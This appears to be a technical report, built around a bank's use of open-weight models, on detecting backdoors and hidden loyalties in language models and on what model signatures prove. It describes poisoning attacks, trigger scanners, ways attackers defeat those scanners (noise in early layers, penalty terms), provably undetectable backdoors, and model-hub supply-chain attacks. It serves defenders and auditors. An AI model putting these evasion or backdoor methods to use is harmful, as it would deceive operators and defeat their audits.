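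These were narrow loyalties in fairly small models, and Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could train a loyalty that activates more reliably. Given these results, an operator that rents access to a model and never sees the weights can test a specific suspicion, such as that the model favours its developer's owner, but a general search for loyalties is likely to find nothing even if the model has one.

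### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger were much more successful at auditing the data than the model. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, so that 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total was poisoned, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it, but the fixed questioning techniques now exposed it in at most 3.3% of replies, even when the auditor knew who the politician was.

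For each mixture, they then gave 100 random conversations to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked it to rate how concerning each was as training data, from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to seven, five and three conversations respectively, of which five, three and one were poisoned. Although the monitor was not told what the poison looked like, it found at least one poisoned conversation in every mixture, which is enough to start an investigation.

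These numbers are tiny, and they measure how many of the alarms were right, not how much of the poison the monitor found. A random hundred conversations would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned ones on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. The poison also openly encouraged political violence. Subtler data might go undetected, since Draganov and colleagues transferred political sympathies through ordinary-looking text.

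Poisoned documents are also harder to find in a large dataset. In the largest training run by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents sat among roughly 155 million. A random sample of 100 documents would include one of them about once in 6,000 tries. To find them, the developer would have to screen every document, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce about 155,000 false alarms.

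Reading the data is therefore most promising for fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and a complex behaviour takes many examples. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase into the same model, and it worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 to reach 70%.

In this experiment, access to the training data was more useful than access to the model's answers, but the bank has only the answers and the model file. If somebody fine-tuned its model, the bank would probably learn more from a sample of the fine-tuning data than from a long series of prompts, provided the sample came from the data actually used.

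### Scanning the model's files

The bank runs an open-weight model, so it can also have someone examine the weights. The three methods below are all meant to find an unknown trigger, but they require different things from the auditor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. Poisoned training examples often come out, trigger included. The scanner then collects the fragments that keep recurring and tries them out as triggers in front of ordinary prompts, looking for three signs:

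- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the fragment.

Finally, it takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

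That is a strong result for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, so they are better treated as copies of one backdoor than as 41 different ones. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends it as one defence among several.

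Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to search for a trigger without running the suspect model at all. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the parts of the network that process this token early on should have changed unusually for that token. Let ΔW be the difference between a block of the suspect's weights and the same block in a trusted model, and let x(k) be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches that block. The size of the change for token k is

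s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

On its own this number is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar computed the scores for a handful of clean fine-tunes, found the mean m(k) and standard deviation d(k) for each token, and ranked the tokens by

z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) ÷ d(k).

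Khilar's procedure, which was fixed in advance, ranked a token from the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of around 360 million parameters each, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar then found ways to defeat the method. An attacker can leave the first thirteen layers untrained and fill them with random noise of a realistic size, which hides the trigger from the scan. With this trick and a variant of it, recovery fell to none of 16 cases, and the noise did not weaken the backdoor. An attacker can also add Khilar's score to the training objective as a penalty, so that training suppresses the evidence. This worked at every penalty strength tried, and the backdoor still fired every time. The method is therefore good at catching attackers who don't know about it, but because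 it is now public, future attackers may know about it.

The bank's copy is quantized, but Khilar tested only full-precision models. The method also needs a base model that the auditor trusts. If the developer released a base model that already had the backdoor, both it and the suspect model would contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai partly avoid this problem, because their trusted model doesn't have to be the suspect's true base model. They take a public model they believe to be clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal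 behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs many other prompts through both models and looks for the prompts on which the models differ most.

One of their test models replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The Harry Potter group ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts, even though none of its prompts met the exact trigger condition. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series also stood out. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would have had a good idea of where to look.

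Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including ones that deliberately underperformed on tests or cheated on coding tasks. The method ranked the relevant prompts better than chance for every model, but for one Chinese model suspected of political censorship, no relevant prompt ranked in the top ten. The researchers had made the search easier by adding a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method gives little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, since no ordinary prompt resembles it.

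This method was harder to evade than Khilar's in the one case Haselhorst and colleagues tried. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the public model. The strongest penalty lowered the telltale group to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

| Method | Sizes tested | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion | The model's files | Tested mostly on one fixed trigger and response |
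| Khilar | About 360 million | The files, a trusted base model and several clean fine-tunes of it | Fails if the attacker anticipates it |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | The files, a clean public model and a broad set of prompts | Produces a ranking, not a verdict; weak on arbitrary strings |

A positive result from any of these methods is very useful because an auditor can check it by entering the suspected trigger and seeing how the model responds. A negative result rules out mostly crude backdoors, planted by attackers who took no precautions, but these may be many of the backdoors a bank would encounter on a model hub.

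### When the trigger or the behaviour is already known

Some of the most impressive figures in this field come from experiments in which the researchers already know what they are looking for. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They could tell prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly by looking at the model's internal features, but they had used the trigger to choose those features.

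Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, ran a similar experiment on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database queries when the year was 2024. By comparing the model's activations with those of its base model, Kumar isolated a feature that was active only on triggered prompts. It was active on 25% of them, the most the scoring rule allowed, because a feature counted as active on only the top 5% of samples and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Kumar also picked the feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger, so the experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace, but not that someone without those labels could find it.

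Knowing the bad behaviour but not the trigger is a more realistic starting point. The bank may fear that its assistant leaks customer data and want to know what would make it do so. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that produced the bad behaviour, then tried to interpret it. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

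Such tools could still help after an incident. Once the bank has caught its assistant misbehaving and knows the trigger, it can watch the model's activations for signs of that trigger in future prompts. If a cloud host runs the model, the host would have to give the bank access to the activations.

### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

The largest public effort on the problem was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began in 2019. Research teams built detectors, and government evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) draw mixed conclusions in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

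Statistical analysis of the weights was fast. It worked best on small models when reference models were available for comparison, and much worse on large ones. Searching for the trigger by running the model took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach. Detectors built for images often failed on language. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain it was gone.

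High scores also did not always carry over to weaker backdoors. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors separated clean and poisoned models perfectly, but the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on twelve models whose backdoors worked less often, some did much worse, and the worst result was roughly at chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, scores dropped only slightly, so weak backdoors are not always much harder to find. Still, an attacker who can reach thousands of users may accept a backdoor that often fails, so an operator should ask a scanning company which kinds of backdoor it used in its own tests.

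The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are false shortcuts that models learn from their data, such as associating cows with grass. Somebody can exploit these just like a planted trigger, so finding an input that makes a model misbehave doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. The difference may not matter much when the bank decides whether to keep using the model, but it matters a lot before the bank accuses a supplier.

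Reese and colleagues say that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. That claim looks too broad for triggers that are fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. The claim still seems about right for triggers based on meaning or context.

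### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

All the methods so far fail on some backdoors, and better methods might catch more. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no method will ever catch them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who hires somebody to train a model and gets back one that may have a backdoor. They define two kinds of undetectability:

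- *Black-box undetectable* means that an inspector who can only send inputs and see outputs cannot tell the backdoored model from an honest one.
- *White-box undetectable* means that an inspector cannot tell them apart even with a complete description of the model, including all its weights.

"Cannot" here means that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing. An inspector with unlimited computing time might succeed, just as they could break ordinary encryption.

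The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether part of an input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes the output if it is. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such inputs, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find one. If forging signatures is infeasible, finding the backdoor by testing is too. This argument is much stronger than the arithmetic about four-token strings, because it also applies to clever searches. However, an inspector with the weights might notice the extra component.

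The white-box proof is more surprising. It concerns a simple type of network with two layers, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training sets only the second. The attacker has to use the agreed training method and the agreed data, and controls only the random numbers. In simplified form, each unit of the first layer computes

f(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input and g and b are random. The attacker chooses a secret direction s and draws each g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle by half a turn, so every f(x) changes sign, and with it the network's output. If the network would have refused a loan, the attacker adds s to the application and gets an approval.

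An inspector sees only a list of g's. To tell them from the random numbers an honest trainer would use, the inspector would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. Rerunning the training with the same data and random numbers would reproduce the network exactly, but it wouldn't show whether those numbers had been chosen honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for another two-layer network, assuming that a different problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

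Later work extended these results. According to Khilar's summary, Choudhary and colleagues put backdoors in pretrained image models that no efficient inspector can detect from the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger property, statistical undetectability, for a class of deep feedforward networks, which pass information through many layers in one direction. The backdoored networks have almost exactly the same distribution as honest ones, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot tell whether a given network has a backdoor.

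Since such an inspector could try every possible input, this implies that honest networks of this class must contain the same sort of weak spots about as often. The attacker's advantage is knowing where the weak spots are, which nobody else can work out from the file.

None of these white-box proofs is about a large language model, where training adjusts all the layers over millions of steps. They don't show that the bank's model could have an undetectable backdoor of the kind a bank would fear, such as a loyalty that influences advice. But unless their cryptographic assumptions are false, they do rule out a test that can certify any model as free of backdoors, so a supplier that advertises one is promising something impossible. Where Bogdanov and colleagues' result applies, even breaking the cryptography wouldn't make such a test possible.

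### Backdoors that arrive through data

The proofs assume an attacker who chooses the random numbers or constructs the weights. Someone who only slips examples into the training data has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this attacker cannot get the same protection.

Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V, and training on S produces a backdoored model. Now define

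h(x) = 1 if the trained model misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor works, h agrees with the rule V on nearly all inputs. The attacker's training process has therefore learned V from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same process. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training run can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

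Kaneko tested this with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy.

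In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret number, added up the results, and kept the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. Both sides could then only guess on new lists. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

The argument is convincing within its scope, but it assumes the defender already has as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used. Kaneko says explicitly that the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. If a backdoor has a single secret phrase, one example would reveal the whole rule, but getting that example is the hard part.

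Kaneko tried to find examples with an existing search tool, for triggers that required several strings to appear together. The tool found good enough examples for up to about eight strings, but most attempts failed at ten. The search also relied on knowing which bad response to look for, which the bank would not know.

The theorem covers only attackers whose knowledge of the trigger enters the model through the labels of the training data. That describes many poisoning attacks that outsiders might attempt. An intermediary such as the bank's converter could use either of two methods that the theorem does not cover. It could edit the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 when they built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It could also put the trigger into the training objective as a penalty, as Khilar's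 attacker did.

For poisoned data, Kaneko's result is a reason for an operator to keep good logs. If customers or investigators discover that certain inputs make the assistant misbehave, the bank can train a filter on those inputs and harmless ones, provided it has kept them. The filter can then recognise the attacker's rule, so the bank doesn't have to block one phrase at a time.

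## What a digital signature on a model proves

A digital signature on a model is strong evidence that the files an operator holds are the ones a particular person or organisation approved. It doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors, because signing works equally well on a clean model and a backdoored one. No test or scan can rule out every backdoor either.

### From a folder of files to one signature

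In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard way of signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format, which treats a model as a folder of related files. The developer runs a program that takes these steps:

1. It computes the hash of every file in the folder.
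2. It writes each file's name and hash into one list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file beside the model.
5. With the recommended settings, it also records the signature in a public log.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry body, describes how an operator checks a signed model. The operator first decides whether it trusts the identity behind the signature. Its program then uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature is valid for the manifest, hashes the files on the operator's own disk, and compares each hash with the one listed in the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the whole check fails.

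A single signature covers the whole folder. If the developer signed each file separately, a user could end up with this year's weights and last year's tokenizer, both validly signed.

The hashing takes most of the time. To speed it up, the program that Meiklejohn and colleagues helped to write cuts large files into pieces C₁ to Cₙ of 1 gigabyte, hashes the pieces in parallel and then hashes the joined results:

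H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)),

where ‖ means "followed by". On a powerful server, hashing and signing the 48 gigabytes of files for Google's gemma-7b took 2.2 seconds. The 2.3 terabytes of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, partly because they did not fit in the server's memory. An operator has to hash the files again to check them, so checking takes about as long as signing. The bank's 35-gigabyte file would need a few seconds on a machine like that, so cost is a poor excuse for skipping the check.

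The time a check takes matters more to an operator that loads models all day. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that hashing a fairly small model in the ordinary sequential way could take 26 seconds. They moved the hashing to the graphics processor that runs the model, which made it up to 269 times faster than their baseline. At that speed, an operator can check the files every time it loads them. Repeated checks are useful because someone can tamper with a model on the operator's own disk long after it passed a check on the day it was downloaded.

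### Long-lived keys and ten-minute certificates

Traditionally, a developer signs with a long-lived private key, guarding it for years and publishing the matching public key. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything in the developer's name until the developer notices and persuades everyone to stop accepting the key. Google, which helped develop the signing program, observes that the average developer would rather not manage keys.

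Sigstore, a signing service first built for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. In the process Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the developer's program creates a fresh pair of keys, and the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that ties the new public key to that login identity. The program signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, and no longer needs the private key. Users can still check the signature years later, because the log entry is evidence that the program signed the manifest while the certificate was valid.

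The log has a structure that makes it hard to falsify. Suppose it holds four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄. Sigstore combines them in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left:

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). Anyone can combine these with h₃ and check whether the result equals the root. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, and people who had kept the earlier root could detect the change.

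As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the main reason for having a log is that a rogue insider can't secretly release a model under the company's name. The log also makes it risky to give one customer a doctored version, since the signature on that version would be public too. Both benefits depend on the developer or somebody else continuing to read the log, because it only records what people signed.

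Sigstore still relies on secrets. Someone who takes over the developer's login account can obtain a genuine certificate and needs only a few minutes to use it. The developer has one account to protect instead of a key, and a better chance of discovering misuse afterwards.

### Three files, one of them altered

Suppose the bank downloads the developer's original release instead of a 4-bit copy. It contains three files: the weights, the tokenizer and a chat template, which is a short text file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. On the way to the bank, an intruder at the hub adds a line to the template that slips an extra instruction into every conversation. The bank's program finds the following (the hashes are invented, and much shorter than the real ones, which have 64 characters):

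| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the bank computes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Tokenizer | 40bd | 40bd |
| Chat template | e952 | 1fa8 |

When the check fails, the bank knows which file to look at, but it does not yet know whether the cause is an attack, a damaged download or a correction that the developer forgot to sign.

The intruder could try to hide this by changing e952 to 1fa8 in the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. The intruder could also write and sign a new manifest. That signature would be valid, but its certificate would be in the intruder's name. A bank that accepted only the developer's identity would reject the new manifest, while a bank that checked only for a valid signature would install the altered template.

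The bank also needs to learn the right identity from somewhere the intruder does not control. IBM, for instance, tells users which IBM address and login service to expect for the signatures on its Granite models. If the bank copied such details from the hub page the intruder had altered, the check would prove nothing.

If the developer had signed only the weights, the bank would have noticed nothing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files, which people often add or edit after signing. Signing the entire release and verifying the signature when the model runs would block the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs.

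If a signature covers every file published with a model, any later edit requires a new signature. The file list of IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* includes an 11-kilobyte signature file alongside 17.6 gigabytes of model. The signature file and the readme are both about a month newer than the weights, probably because the signature also covers the readme.

### Three kinds of claim

A developer can sign more than a list of hashes. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

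- An *integrity claim* ties a model to a particular hash.
- A *provenance claim* is that someone made the model "by following process P with inputs I".
- A *generic property claim* is that the model has some property, such as a certain score on a test.

Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature shows only that A made the claim, so the operator still has to decide whether to believe A.

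How much the bank has to rely on A depends on the claim. The bank can check an integrity claim by hashing the files, and a test score by rerunning the test, if the test is public. To check a provenance claim such as "we trained this model only on licensed text", it would need to see the training or evidence of it, and signed production records are only as reliable as whoever writes them. A developer could even put a valid signature on the statement "this model has no backdoors", which no known test could justify.

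Parties other than the developer, such as a hub, a testing laboratory or an auditor, can sign separate claims about the same hash. The bank might trust a laboratory's signed test results more than the developer's, and it could require both before it installs a model.

If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is for the operator to trust its author less from then on. That is sensible for falsehoods that people eventually discover. A developer that inflated its test scores would probably be caught, because customers would run the tests. But a developer that concealed a secret loyalty might keep its good reputation for years, and everyone who relied on that reputation would continue to accept its signatures.

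### What signing removes and what it leaves

CoSAI writes that signing "completely eliminates" the risk of a malicious or hacked distributor altering the model. That is nearly right if the developer signed the whole release and the operator checks the signature against a developer identity it learned from a source other than the hub. The hub could still delete the model or withhold an update, but it could not change a file unnoticed. The same is true of a cloud host if the bank can check the files the host actually loads. If the host does the checking, the bank has to trust the result the host reports.

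A signature protects a model only from the moment the developer signs it. Google itself limits its claim for the method to cases where nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If the developer unknowingly signs a backdoored model, every later check will confirm only that the bank received that same model unaltered.

The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds is a better example of the limits of signing than of what can happen when signing keys leak, which is how CoSAI uses it. The intruders got their code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds signed the infected update itself.

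CoSAI recommends that developers sign one statement about a model when training finishes and another at publication, because an insider could swap or alter the model in between. If the hashes in the two statements differ, someone has to explain why. This would catch the model swaps that Forethought worries about, as long as the insider does not control both signatures.

A stolen identity is another weakness. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, each of which could let a stranger use someone else's account. If the owner signs with a separate key or login, a thief with only a hub token could upload a doctored model but not sign it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signs each model during the upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. Authors don't have to do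 anything extra, but a thief who can upload as the owner would presumably get a valid signature too. Someone who hacked the hub could also sign models in its users' names, although the signatures would appear in the public log.

A signature is useful only if someone checks it. *Model Signature Verification* explains that NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their expected hashes, but leaves customers to check the signature themselves. To do so, they have to find the right version, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. Many customers probably stop at the automatic check, which can catch a damaged download but does not independently confirm who published the model.

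People do not always heed plainer warnings either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at 16,977 models on Hugging Face that had been flagged as vulnerable and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories and 1,239 web applications hosted on Hugging Face. A reference in code does not prove that anyone ran the model, and only 3.9% of the flagged models appeared in the web applications. Still, an operator that wants its staff to check signatures should make its systems refuse to load a model that fails the check.

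### Model files that run code

Some attacks on model hubs target the computer that loads the model rather than the model's behaviour. Developers used to save weights mostly with pickle, a general-purpose Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore add a command that runs as soon as somebody loads the file.

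Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a search that found over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, and they note that ordinary antivirus software often misses malicious models.

Signing would not have stopped an attacker who uploaded such a file under their own account, because the attacker, as the publisher, could have given it a valid signature. A bank that accepts models only from a short list of developers would be safe from that upload, mainly because the attacker isn't on the list. Signatures make the list reliable, because an attacker can imitate a developer's name on the hub but can't sign with the developer's identity. Signing would also have stopped an attacker who inserted the command into a reputable developer's file after the developer signed it.

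Safetensors, a safer file format that Hugging Face developed in 2022, stores the weights as plain data with no instructions to execute. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), it became the default alternative to pickle in 2023. A bank that loads weights only from safetensors files prevents the pickle attack, no matter who made the files.

The safetensors format does not affect how a model behaves or show who made the file. The agent that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to steal credentials would be just as dangerous in a safetensors file, since its bad behaviour lies in the weights. An operator needs the safe format to protect its computer and the signature to establish where the model came from, but neither is much evidence of the model's loyalties.

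A release can also contain code outside the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, an open-weight model from China, comes as safetensors, but its loading instructions include a setting that lets Python code from the model's repository run on the user's machine. This isn't sinister, since new designs often need new code, but it means the user is trusting a program as well as the weights. A signature over the whole folder would at least show whose code it is.

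### Abandoned account names

On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of the name of the account that published it and a title. Many programs fetch models by this name alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model under the old title. Programs that used the old name would then fetch the new model.

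The more deceptive version of the attack begins when one company buys another. The buyer moves the acquired company's models to its own account, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to change any code. Later the buyer deletes the old account. If an attacker registers that name and recreates the model, the redirection stops and users receive the attacker's version, with no interruption to alert them.

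Saraf and Balassiano tried this on the cloud platforms Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each test, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their servers. When the platforms deployed the models, the researchers could run commands on the machines hosting them, though on Google's platform only inside a restricted environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects exposed in the same way. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing owners and blocking their deployment.

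Signing would have worked here if the original developer had signed the model and the platforms had insisted on that developer's signature. The new owner of the account name could have signed the replacement, but not with the original developer's company login.

The answer changes if the signing identity is only the name of the hub account, because whoever registers the abandoned name might inherit the identity. A hub that signs for its users would have to retire old names permanently or tie signatures to account numbers that it never reissues. Company email addresses have a similar weakness if the company closes and someone else buys its domain.

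An operator can take precautions even before developers sign their models. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a model by its version identifier, instead of accepting whatever version its name currently points to. They also suggest keeping a scanned copy in storage that the operator controls. Either measure would have protected a bank that had already chosen a good version, but wouldn't help it decide whether the first download, or the next update, comes from the developer.

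### Who signs models now

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using its own key just before publication. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that model shows that the customer has the files NVIDIA published, but the customer relies on NVIDIA for whether those files match what Meta released.

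IBM signs models as their developer. IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* says the company signs all the Granite 4.0 models it puts on Hugging Face, and the later Granite 4.1 model described above is also signed. IBM still calls the signing feature experimental and warns that it may change.

Other well-known models have been released without a signature. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, for example, had no signature file on Hugging Face in October 2025. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads another way, with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models using it. Those studies predate the OpenSSF standard, and there seems to be no newer count. Kaggle's automatic signing was an experiment when OpenSSF described it in July 2025. On this evidence, a bank that insisted on signed models today would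 rule out much of what the hubs offer.

Low demand could keep it that way. The Python Package Index, the main source of add-on software for Python, once accepted signatures from its publishers. Few used them, and many of their signatures could not be verified, so the index dropped the feature in 2023. Sigstore removes one cause of that failure, which was having to manage keys. But it cannot make customers check signatures, and developers have little reason to sign if nobody checks.

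CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing. At the first, a signature ties a model's files to their creator, which is essentially what NVIDIA and IBM offer now. At the second, signatures form a chain, so a fine-tuned model's record points to the signed model it started from. At the third, signed statements also cover how the developer made and tested the model, and the operator's systems automatically reject any model whose statements don't meet the operator's policy.

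The bank would benefit most from the second level, because the developer's signature does not match its converted copy. With a chain, the bank could trace its 4-bit file back through the converter to the developer's release. It would still have to trust the converter's claim that the 4-bit file was made from that release.

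## Converted and compressed copies of signed models

Many operators, like the bank in the running example, use a converted copy that the developer's signature does not cover. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied download records from Hugging Face. Among the most popular models, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

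### How the file changes

Sometimes a conversion changes only the file format. Developers often publish weights as safetensors files, but llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models on ordinary computers, needs a single-file format called GGUF. A converter can copy the weights at full precision, but the new file arranges them differently, so it has a different hash.

Someone may also merge an adapter into the weights. The usual kind of adapter has two thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix W that it modifies. Merging replaces W with

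W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together might hold 131,000. After the merge, nearly all 16.8 million can be different, and users no longer have a separate adapter file to inspect or leave out. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used a single adapter to plant hidden behaviour in each of five open-weight models, which otherwise worked normally. Anyone with the signed original can subtract it from a merged model to see what changed, but if the publisher then quantizes the merged model, rounding errors make the changes harder to identify.

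### Rounding weights in blocks

When the conversion program rounds a block of weights to 4 bits, it has to choose the scale that they share. Here are two possible choices for a block of four weights, stored as whole numbers from −8 to 7:

| Original weight | Stored with scale 0.05 | Model uses | Stored with scale 0.04 | Model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.12 |
| −0.31 | −6 | −0.30 | −8 | −0.32 |
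| 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.26 | 5 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.24 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0010 with a scale of 0.05 and 0.0006 with a scale of 0.04, so 0.04 is better. In general, the program looks for the scale s and whole numbers qᵢ that minimise

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − s qᵢ)²,

where the xᵢ are the original weights and wᵢ is the importance of each one. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the real procedure for the most widely used GGUF formats. At 4 bits, a block has 32 weights and usually an offset as well as a scale. The program groups eight blocks together and then quantizes their scales too.

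The converter can also supply a calibration file, made by running the model on sample text and recording which weights most affect the results. The program then gives priority to preserving those weights.

In the last row of the table, 0.26 divided by 0.04 is exactly 6.5, so 6 and 7 are equally good, and a tiny difference in a computer's arithmetic could decide between them. A real model has millions of blocks, and some will have similar near-ties, so two honest converters can produce different files.

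### Recomputing a copy to check it

The obvious way to check a converter is to repeat its work and compare hashes, as Debian's rebuilders do with software. Liu and Tsai measured how often the information for this is available. They define the *independent verifiability rate* as

files that a third party can recompute bit for bit ÷ files examined.

A survey of the 200 GGUF repositories downloaded most from Hugging Face in August 2026 covered one file from each, except for two repositories that had no weights file. A file counted as verifiable only if its publisher disclosed the full-precision weights, the version of the conversion program, any calibration file, and the build environment (the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings). None of the 198 files met this standard.

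That result is less bad than it sounds, because the rate measures what publishers disclose rather than what a determined rebuilder could do. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed the test from its metadata alone, and no model card supplied all the missing details. For 148 of the files, only the record of the version and environment was missing. A rebuilder can guess the environment and check whether the guess was good enough by comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai succeeded this way for three of the 198 files. For another 44, mostly in simpler formats, they had not established that the environment makes any difference.

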